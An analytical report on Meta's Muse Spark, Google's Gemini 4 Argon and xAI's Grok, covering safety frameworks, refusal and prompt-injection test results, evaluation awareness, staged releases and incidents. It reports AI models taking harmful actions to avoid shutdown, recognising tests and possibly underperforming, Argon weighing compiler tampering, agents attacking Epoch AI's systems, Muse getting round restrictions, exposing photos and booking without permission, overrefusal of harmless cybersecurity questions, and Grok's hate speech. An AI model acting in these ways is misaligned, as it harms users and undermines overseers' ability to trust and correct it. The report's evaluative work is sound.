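Meta's most important decision about Muse Spark concerned chemical and biological weapons. The company considered three outcomes: less skilled people obtaining known weapons of low or medium impact, skilled groups obtaining known weapons of high impact, and well-resourced groups developing new biological weapons.

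Meta based the first step, the "high" rating, on tests of the model's abilities. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and slightly above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). It scored 87.3% on a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. Meta considered the model's biological knowledge and troubleshooting substantially better than those of human experts. It gave the "high" rating because it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to making a weapon. The results did not prove that the model could help someone do this, because an attacker also needs materials and practical skill.

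Meta also tested the model on obstacles that an attacker would face. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on chemical threats, 50.0% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an operation. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%. People whom Meta AI refuses to help might therefore get comparable help elsewhere. This does not lower Muse Spark's risk rating, because Meta's framework compares the risk with a world in which attackers have no general-purpose AI. That baseline prevents developers from excusing their own models by pointing to other developers' models.

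For the second step, Meta tested Meta AI as people would use it, with its safeguards on. The product refused 98.0% of prompts in a set of dangerous biology requests and 99.4% in a set about chemical weapons. GPT-5.4 refused 75.4% and 88.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% and 97.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 59.2% and 96.6%. Meta concluded that Muse Spark led its competitors, but the comparison favoured Meta because it tested the other models through their developer interfaces, without the extra filters their makers may use in their own apps.

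At a 98% refusal rate, about one prompt in 50 got through, and someone who keeps rewording a request may succeed more often. Meta says it also has systems to deter persistent misuse and to look for worrying patterns in a user's activity over time. These may be the most important safeguards against a determined attacker, but Meta keeps the details secret to avoid weakening them. Outsiders can compare the refusal rates with those of other models but cannot judge how much the monitoring adds.

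The decision also depended on where people could use the model. Outside developers had no access to Muse Spark in April, and Meta postponed a full assessment of the third outcome, new biological weapons, until a future release made one necessary. In July, Meta opened version 1.1 to developers, who can connect the model to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a score of 55.2% on complex biological design tasks, up from 39.2% for the first version. Meta kept the "high" rating for the first two outcomes and added safeguards for developer use, but did not state a separate rating for the third.

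### How the safeguards changed the assistant

Meta tested up to three forms of Muse Spark. One had no training to refuse, which helps to show the most the model can do. Another was the finished model without filters or product instructions, and the third was Meta AI itself. Meta tested the assistant in its default Instant mode and in a slower Thinking mode. The results show how much a product can differ from its model:

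| Test | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or overly agreeable answers | 62.9% | 50.1% (Thinking) |
| Successful attempts to get help with cyberattacks | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmless cybersecurity questions | 11.0% | 30.3% (Instant), 17.6% (Thinking) |
| Refusals of harmless cybersecurity tasks using tools | 4.3% | 34.7% (Instant), 27.2% (Thinking) |
| Refusals in a general set of harmless requests | 8.0% | 5.1% (Instant) |

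The product flattered people less often than the model did, about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 (50.9%) but more often than GPT-5.4 (45.4%). Its extra defences did little against cyber misuse in this test, because the model already refused most such requests. They also made the default assistant almost three times as likely to refuse an innocent question about cybersecurity. For example, Meta AI might refuse to explain how to secure a home network when Muse Spark alone would have answered.

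These results may not last. Meta warns that it updates the product often, so they apply only to the period around the launch.

### The agent tests

Muse Spark did much worse in tests of agents. AgentDojo measures how often a model obeys hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). ART is an outside company's test of the same weakness. AgentHarm counts how often a model agrees to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. Another test, of "agentic misalignment", puts the model in invented situations and counts harmful actions it takes on its own initiative, for example to avoid being shut down. Lower scores are better in all four:

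| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| ART | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentHarm | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Agentic misalignment | 47.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Muse Spark as against the next-weakest model. A low overall refusal rate partly explains Muse Spark's AgentHarm result, since it was also the least likely to refuse harmless tasks of the same kind (6.8%, compared with 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.6). But Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost the same share of harmless tasks (6.9%) and still carried out fewer harmful ones.

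Meta replied that the tests of prompt injection and misuse were "a forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system". Most of the tests assume that the user has connected the assistant to outside tools, such as an email account, which Meta AI did not allow at the time. This was a reasonable argument for releasing the model in April, because hidden instructions in an email can't do much harm if the assistant can't read or send email.

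The argument stopped applying only about ten weeks after the full report, when Meta said in its July report on version 1.1 that the assumption about connected tools "applies to the current deployment setting". By then the model was much stronger. Its AgentDojo score had fallen to 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and its ART score was 0.3%. It complied with 3.4% of AgentHarm requests, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 26.0% because Meta used a checked subset of the test. The misalignment score fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta still found the model weaker than the best competing models in some situations, such as when the hidden instructions were in a file.

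Meta therefore fixed most of the measured weakness before it reported that the risk applied. The remaining 0.7% success rate still matters for a product with many users. A million attempts like those in AgentDojo would produce 7,000 successful attacks, compared with 117,000 at the April rate. The real number could be lower, because Meta tested without the additional defences a product can have, or higher, because attackers adapt.

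Meta also updated the model itself in July. It had rated the first Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks, and *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that tests by the security company Irregular supported that rating. Version 1.1, released three months later, solved 92.9% of the challenges in one standard set, up from 65.4%, and reproduced 59.0% of the real software flaws in another, up from 43.5%. It still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at longer attacks, but Meta decided that it could no longer rule out a "high" rating and added safeguards.

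Meta also offers a mode called Contemplating, in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. This could make the same trained network more capable, so Meta assessed it separately. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the risk levels are the same as for Muse Spark.

### A model that recognises tests

Before the launch, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Meta disclosed in its launch announcement that the model often called Apollo's scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

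Meta's own tests gave lower rates. Muse Spark mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the model's training text included public tests or discussions of them. Meta found almost no such remarks in its tests of dangerous abilities.

These figures count only what the model writes down. Meta also tested how well models could identify an evaluation when asked directly. Muse Spark scored 42.9%, about the same as GPT-5.4 (43.8%) and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.4%). Muse Spark may therefore be unusual mainly in how often it mentions that it might be being tested. If so, another model could be just as aware of being tested but mention it less, so a low rate of such remarks would not be very reassuring.

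Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then behaves differently. Meta looked for such an effect in 20 evaluations and found it in three. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to launch, and most used publicly available material. Meta called the effect limited and released the model. If the 20 were a random sample, the true share of affected evaluations could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so the result doesn't show that the problem is rare.

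The finding weakens the case for release most where Muse Spark was rated "moderate or lower", because those ratings depend on the model doing badly, and a model that hides its abilities in a test looks less dangerous. Muse Spark still scored well enough to be rated "high" for chemical and biological risk, and holding back could not have made that rating too severe. Meta found no convincing evidence that Muse Spark was holding back, but acknowledged that behavioural tests cannot rule out a model sophisticated enough to do so while making the whole evaluation look credible. Irregular's tests provide a check from outside Meta, but a model could hold back in those too.

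Muse Spark was honest in 89.1% of cases in a test of whether models lie under pressure, and it never cheated in a test that tempts models to do so. If it behaved well partly because it suspected a test, it could behave worse with real users. The refusal tests are somewhat more reliable evidence, since Meta AI uses filters as well as the model's own judgement, and the filters do not depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

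One of the threat scenarios for loss of control in Meta's framework is that a model's performance in tests "consistently fails to predict deployment behavior". Meta judged that Muse Spark was well short of this. The best way to check would be to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior among real users, and Meta had an opportunity to do that when it gave early checkpoints to a small share of users. Publishing the comparison would have strengthened Meta's case more than another set of benchmark scores.

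### The delayed agent

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to calls to slow AI development with a post saying that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post. He was referring to Muse, a personal agent that uses the Muse Spark model, not to the model itself.

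Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Reuters that the company first delayed the agent in April to make it more secure, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). That same month, Meta released a model that could not use people's outside accounts, while holding back the agent, which depended on them. The delay is consistent with the poor results on AgentDojo and AgentHarm, although Shah did not link it to any particular test.

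Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September, six days after it released Muse Spark 1.3. People can talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and can let it read their email, book travel and buy things. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, which checks everything Muse tries to do on the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user to approve it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small step may start approving without reading.

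Shah said the extra work had allowed the agent to "hit the minimum bar" for release. But in internal posts seen by Reuters, employees were still reporting faults during launch week. In one case, the agent got around its restrictions and exposed an employee's personal photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

More reports followed as the audience grew. By November people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, which carried a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts. One employee who had never discussed banking with Muse received bank balances that were not his. Another said the agent had booked a non-refundable holiday rental without permission. A third received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly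 connected.

Meta called these isolated incidents and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations that it had already dealt with. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people. Two dozen posts among millions of users also don't show how often the faults occur. But Reuters and outside experts confirmed that the Signal case was not a hallucination by reproducing it on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. On those devices, Muse read messages using broad permissions that people had granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

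The problem lay in what the product had permission to read, so a better model would not have prevented it. Meta had found some evidence of a related danger in April, when it tested whether Muse Spark revealed personal information in the wrong context. On a measure that counts the worst of several cases, the model inappropriately disclosed 78.3% of personal details at least once, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4 and 82.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta noted that the test concerned agents and did not yet apply to Meta AI. The July report, which covers a version with connected tools, has no section on this kind of privacy.

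Meta's framework calls for a new report, where appropriate, when new tools or software for running an agent materially increase a model's abilities in the three catastrophic domains. Reading someone's private messages would not count as such an increase, even if it matters a great deal to that person. Zuckerberg argued that companies have enough reason to be careful because they face significant liability if their models cause harm, but Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

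### Teenagers and everyday harm

The agent is for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta AI has a younger audience, and its treatment of teenagers caused a scandal the year before Muse Spark was released.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages containing staff guidelines on what the company's chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said that these passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

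Later that month Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated Meta AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Its testers used accounts registered to teenagers, and in some conversations the assistant helped them plan suicide or encouraged eating disorders. Meta replied that it does not permit such content and was working on the problems. It then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which have invented personalities, while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the main assistant.

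All of this happened before Muse Spark, so it doesn't show how the new model treats teenagers. It does show a weakness in tests that count how many answers break a developer's own rules. Under the rules Reuters found, a romantic reply to a child could have passed. A low violation rate is reassuring only if the rules are good, and outsiders cannot judge rules that the company keeps private.

Meta's catastrophic-risk framework would not have caught the problem either. It covers a harm only if the harm is catastrophic, has a plausible cause that Meta can simulate, would be impossible without general-purpose AI, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that gradually makes a teenager's eating disorder worse is outside its scope, even if this happens to thousands of people. Meta says it deals with other serious harms through separate safety processes.

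Those processes include content-safety tests of Meta AI, which cover many kinds of harmful content in several languages, and images as well as text. Meta also tests against its child-safety policies and automatically monitors live conversations. These tests do cover the product people use, but Meta says its summary of this work provides no quantitative results. Meta says only that Meta AI met internal thresholds "informed by competitive benchmark systems", so a product could presumably pass by being about as safe as its rivals.

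Meta reported that the assistant refused 99.4% of a set of requests about chemical weapons, but not how often it gave a bad answer to a teenager who mentioned self-harm. OpenAI published such a figure for GPT-5, and Meta could have done the same without helping anyone misuse the product.

Tests of conversations also don't cover harm to people who never use the assistant. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had let people use its new image models to alter other people's public Instagram photos without asking those people for explicit permission. Many Instagram users were outraged. Their complaint was about whose photos Meta had made available by default, so the images themselves could have passed every content test.

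## Google's staged release of Gemini 4 Argon

Meta put Muse Spark into its assistant on the day it introduced the model, but Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Google announced the frontier model on 30 September 2026, and for the first 13 days its only customers were cybersecurity specialists Google trusted. Developers and paying subscribers got access on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards and the tests of both.

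### From cyber defenders to subscribers

The first customers were in Google's Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners the company's models with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google promised these customers and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, the safeguards against helping with attacks. Defenders do much of the same work as attackers, such as looking for flaws and checking whether someone could exploit them, so ordinary safeguards hinder them too. Safeguards in Meta AI similarly interfered with harmless cybersecurity questions.

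Google chose trustworthy users for this group instead of filtering their requests. This approach fails if someone steals a defender's account or an insider abuses one.

Google set no date for the next stage. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*, it planned to wait for tests by US government agencies, in which it took part voluntarily, and by a small group of partners. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that Google first wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection, its monitoring, and the closed environments in which it runs agents.

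| Date (2026) | Who gained access | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Fairwind defenders and Google's own teams | Argon without cyber guardrails |
| 13 October | Developers, and Pro and Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app and AI Mode | Argon with safeguards |
| Late October | A subset of cyber defenders | Gemini 4 Carbon |

The second stage was broader than Google had first indicated. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that the company would begin with paying developers and subscribers to Ultra, which costs at least $100 a month in the US. On 13 October Google also included the $20 Pro plan. People still needed a subscription to use the model in the Gemini app or AI Mode, although the web page for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the announcement by Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu, is titled "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Paying for a subscription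 doesn't make someone trustworthy, so Google depended on its safeguards from this point.

### What Google could learn in 13 days

Google said it would gather feedback from early testers while it adjusted the guardrails. People who use a version without guardrails can show Google what legitimate security work looks like, which helps it decide what a filter should allow, but they cannot notice when a filter blocks a harmless request or lets a dangerous one through. To learn whether the filter works, Google would need some of them to use the protected version too. Google's stated aims for the period also don't show which safeguards changed because of defenders' findings.

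The first stage was partly meant to give defenders a head start, and 13 days is enough for some of them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that a UK government service had cut the time it took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. An organisation that takes eight days could have fixed any weakness it found by 5 October before Argon reached the public, but 13 days is too short for one that takes 50. Google said at the start that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, but did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

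The first stage could also reveal faults in the model. If 1,000 defenders each sent 100 requests a day, they would send 1.3 million in 13 days. If none of these caused a particular failure, Google could be 95% confident that it occurred less than once in about 430,000 requests. However, this result would apply only to similar security requests, and 13 days would be too short to reveal harm that builds up over weeks.

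Google could realistically have adjusted a filter or an instruction in this time. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT's system prompt three days after it began releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Retraining Argon and repeating every test would have been much harder, so Google presumably finished most of that work before 30 September.

At the end of October, Google again chose cyber defenders as the first users of its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Google plans to extend access gradually to more trusted partners before offering the model to developers, businesses and consumers, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). When Google's own teams used Carbon for coding, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with their instructions fell by almost 80%. If Google was comparing Carbon with Argon, which subscribers had already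 been using for two weeks, then Argon had caused nearly five times as many alerts in similar work.

### How Google decides whether a model is too dangerous

Google assessed Argon under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it published in April 2026. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the dangers of models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. Google deals with other harms, such as wrong health answers, under separate policies.

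For each danger, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. This set defines a threshold that Google calls a critical capability level. The April version added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set tracked levels for weapons and for loss of human control, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

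Choosing the scenarios involves a good deal of judgement. Google based the weapons scenarios for its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its staff's opinions. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is little historical data, but still used them to decide which scenarios mattered most.

Google then runs what it calls early warning evaluations, in which testers try to draw out everything the model can do. They give it more computing time and connect it to scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Google does this because attackers may try harder than its testers to bring out a dangerous ability. The exception is AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it also uses its own progress with the model as evidence.

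The framework requires Google to fully assess a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible body within the company accepts the remaining risk. In principle, this exception could cover a stage like Argon's first, so that trusted users would receive a model before Google had fully assessed its dangers. That would be hard to justify for a version without guardrails.

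If the model is below every level, Google considers the risk acceptable. If it crosses an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may respond by changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but it also lets a company respond to a warning by making later warnings less likely.

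If the model reaches a critical level, Google can release it only after writing a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" must approve it. Google's chapter on governance does not identify this body, whereas Meta names the two officers who make its decisions.

The size of a release can affect the decision, since Google says small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones. The same safeguards could therefore be good enough for 1,000 defenders but not for a search engine. The framework gives no figures for how much stronger safeguards should be for larger audiences.

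Google may also consider other companies' models. Like Meta, it decides whether a model has reached a misuse level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. But when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can argue that its model adds little danger because a rival has released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. This argument may be correct for any single release, but if every developer used it, the company with the weakest safeguards would set the standard for the rest.

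### Cyberattacks, from threat to safeguard

A model reaches Google's critical level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Such an attack requires finding a flaw, working out how to exploit it and getting into a working system. Companies test models on each of these tasks.

Google's internal test covered complex code in 20 programming languages. Wiz, Google's cloud security business, had models probe live web systems without seeing the source code. Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the points open to attack, finding flaws, and producing evidence that an attack would work.

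The published scores for both Gemini 4 models include several tests of this kind:

| Test | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing security flaws (CWE-bench) | 68% | 71.0% |
| Finding flaws in real software (SEC-bench Pro) | | 88.2% |
| Working out whether flaws can be exploited (ExploitGym) | | 54.8% |

Argon scored the same as GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 at fixing flaws. That ability would be useful to a software company, but the score doesn't show how much Argon would help an attacker. Carbon's scores come from tests without guardrails, so they cannot show which requests the public version would carry out.

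Google's assessment of Argon was more serious than those of earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google said of Argon that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", according to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Argon report on his blog, thezvi. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. One of the thresholds was the critical level for cyberattacks.

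The wording leaves the formal result unclear. A model that may be approaching a critical level may not have reached it, and the framework requires a safety case only for a model that has. Meta was clearer about Muse Spark, giving it a "high" rating when it could not rule that rating out. Google said it had added safeguards in response to Argon's abilities, which suggests it took a similarly cautious view in practice.

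The safeguards for the public version include trained refusal, filters and action against accounts that misuse the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes filters called probes, which use activity inside the model to detect requests for help with attacks. Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini. They need little computing power, which is important when a company has to check every message from a large audience.

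Google tests these safeguards separately from the model's abilities. The report has sections on how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and withstand deliberate attacks, for cyber misuse and for biological and chemical harm. A developer needs to test both abilities and safeguards because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer in public use than a weaker model with poor ones.

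Safeguards don't help if someone steals the network, because a thief can remove them. For models at the critical cyber level, Google recommends protection against well-resourced criminals and dishonest employees. It acknowledges that hostile states might want such a model, but argues that stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation because defenders can use AI too. This argument depends on defenders repairing their systems quickly. The UK government's earlier average of 50 days suggests that they often don't.

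### Biology, manipulation and loss of control

Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level for biological weapons. A model reaches this level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The summary refers specifically to biological information, so the concern is that Argon could supply knowledge.

Google's summary does not list manipulation among the critical levels that Google could not rule out. A model would reach the manipulation level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage. The level concerns people deliberately misusing a model, so it would not obviously cover an assistant that gradually makes its users more dependent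 on it.

Google has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Google found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the research from end to end. Google also says that teams using Argon shipped 35% more code, which is compatible with this finding because writing code is only one part of research.

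Loss of human control was the third area of concern in the summary. Google defines the tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" as the point at which it cannot rule out that a model, without further safeguards, could significantly undermine human control. It could not rule out that Argon was approaching this level. Both the definition and the finding describe only what Google could not rule out, so neither is evidence that Argon would undermine human control. Under the framework, Google regularly assesses the remaining risk from a model at this level, including the risk from its own internal use. A staged public release does not reduce the risk from internal use, because employees have the model before anyone else.

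### Who tested Argon from outside

The report has sections on independent testing for biology, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google also said on 30 September that both its own and outside red teams had tested the safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse. Wiz's results are not independent evidence because Google owns Wiz.

The UK government's AI Security Institute was also testing Argon. On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan said its scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of new models including Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute gets access before release through voluntary agreements with developers. In the reported remarks, Narayan gave no findings and did not say which version of Argon the institute had or whether the model's safeguards were on.

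Google released Argon to subscribers the next day. The institute may have started much earlier and given Google its main results before the release. If it had only just begun, its findings could not have affected the decision to release the model, but Google could still use them to improve the safeguards because Argon runs on Google's servers.

Other outsiders could test Argon only after the wider release. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent* reports that on 20 October, during a stress test by Trajectory Labs, AI agents began trying to break into the systems of Epoch AI, a real research organisation. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Argon with its standard safeguards on, but Epoch AI had not independently confirmed which models were involved. Because the test put the agents under unusual pressure, it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does suggest that 13 days of use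 by defenders had not exposed every serious failure.

### The tests closest to everyday use

One of Argon's best results was for resistance to indirect prompt injection, a serious danger for any assistant that reads email or web pages. In a test by Gray Swan, hidden instructions succeeded against Argon in 0.7% of attacks. Google's earlier figure of 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro came from a different test, so comparing them overstates the improvement.

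At a rate of 0.7%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Carbon resisted every attack in the same test, although that doesn't prove its failure rate is zero.

Google also reported fewer false statements, with hallucinations down by more than two thirds according to Mowshowitz. The rate could have fallen from 9% to just under 3% or from 0.9% to just under 0.3%, which would mean very different numbers of wrong answers in a product with millions of users. Mowshowitz also reports that Argon gave better answers about physical and mental health and improved on the model card's measures of content safety, tone and refusals.

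Argon can write up to a million tokens, or fragments of text, in one response, up from 64,000. Google expects it to work through hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run. Tests of short questions cover very little of such use.

Argon was also much more likely than earlier models to recognise when it was being tested. Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on whether this affected its behaviour. He quotes reasoning in which Argon considered tampering with a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, but decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon behaved well in this case, but its reason for doing so might not apply when it expects nobody to be watching. A single passage cannot show how often Argon reasons this way.

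The biology chapter has a section on awareness of tests and deliberate underperformance. As with Muse Spark, underperformance would matter most in the areas where the developer saw less danger. For Argon, those were manipulation and AI research.

Most of these results concern the model or its general safeguards, and few describe a particular Google product. According to the model card, Argon is available in products including the Gemini app, AI Mode and several services for developers and businesses. None of the section headings in the report's chapters on safeguards and misuse mention these products, or Search or Workspace (Google's office software). Google's product teams run their own tests before a launch, so they may have assessed Argon within these products separately.

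AI Mode adds web pages to what the model reads, and Workspace can add private email and documents. Under Google's framework, a new version needs a full assessment only if its abilities have grown. Giving the same version access to more private data may not count as a growth in abilities, even though it increases the harm that a successful prompt injection can do. Google's rule about the scale of a release gives it a reason to reconsider the risk when a model moves to a larger product, but only if the model has already reached one of the framework's levels.

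### Scores without a scale

Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the 217-page report but found it frustrating to read. He often could not tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of switching between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison so that Argon always won, with sycophancy as his clearest example.

The complaint about scores is well founded. Google wrote that its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but a reader who doesn't know the thresholds can't tell how well the model did. The framework also describes how the company sets alert thresholds without giving any numbers. Google has a reason to keep some numbers private, because detailed results on weapons could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to thresholds for flattery or needless refusals.

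The shifting comparisons are harder to judge. Either older model can be a fair baseline, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was an earlier large model (Google dropped its planned 3.5 Pro) and Gemini 3.8 Flash was newer. In its summary, Google compares Argon with 3.1 Pro on forbidden content, and also claims that Argon significantly outperforms 3.8 Flash "on all tests" in a later chapter. These comparisons could mislead if Google chose them after seeing the results. Suppose 30% of 3.1 Pro's answers were flattering, 20% of 3.8 Flash's and 25% of Argon's. Google could truthfully report an improvement over 3.1 Pro, but a subscriber who switched from Flash would get more flattery. Google could resolve this by publishing both comparisons for every measure.

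Mowshowitz also thought the report often concentrated on the wrong details, and its table of contents gives some support for this. The assessment of manipulation takes up about eleven pages, while the assessment of cyberattacks, a danger Google could not rule out, takes up about two. The comparison is a little unfair because the cyber chapter has other sections and the safeguards have their own chapter. Page counts are also a crude measure of the quality of evidence.

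He is more broadly concerned that AI companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He considers the three major laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, but points out that the method depends on a company's good faith. Google's framework gives the company a great deal of freedom. It states that assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it allows Google to choose the safeguards after a model has reached a level. Fixed rules would be easier to enforce, but they could require the wrong safeguards for a danger that nobody foresaw.

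### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published far less, and later, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. People were already using the model when the first version of its model card came out on 16 April 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) described the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available.

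The technical report is dated 17 June, two months after the card. It contains the detailed results on cyberattacks, including the finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold. Google may have finished these tests much earlier. But people who used the model before the report came out could not check its safety case, and outside researchers could not point out weaknesses in the tests while the release was still small.

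Part of the delay arose because Google tied its detailed report to general availability, so it could let people use a version labeled "preview" for months before the report was due. The current framework ties the full assessment to the first release outside the company, whatever Google calls that release. This closes much of the gap in testing, apart from the exception for trusted testers, but Google could still publish its results late without breaking the rule.

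The public got the documents much sooner with Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Argon's card 13 October, the day subscribers gained access. The safety report is also dated October, which suggests that the Fairwind defenders started before the report was available. The same may be true of Carbon, which had no card on the list as of its newest entry, dated 5 November. Google had announced access to Carbon for defenders about a week earlier. Unlike defenders, who can test a model themselves, everyone else depends on Google's account of it.

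## Grok inside the social network X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceXAI), answers questions in public as well as in private. Anyone on Musk's social network X can mention @grok in a thread, and the bot reads the posts and publishes a reply that every reader of the thread can see. In the Gemini app, only the person who asked Argon a question sees the answer. X has been adding Grok to its service since 2024, to generate text and images and to provide context for users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

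A bad answer in a private chat reaches one person, but a public reply can reach many. If the average public reply has 500 readers, a fault in one reply in 10,000 exposes as many people as a fault in one private answer in 20. The person harmed may never have used Grok, such as a woman whose photo a stranger asks it to alter. Other people's posts also influence Grok's replies, which become part of the thread it reads next. Users can see what others have persuaded it to do and copy them. An advantage of public replies is that outsiders can see and count the failures.

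### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code behind the @grok account. The next day the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. xAI noticed the problem that morning, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), but the update stayed live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

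Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on 11 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller account. The update had accidentally restored instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The company's engineers removed parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour, and blamed three passages. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these instructions, Grok put engagement ahead of its other values and repeated the hate speech already in a thread.

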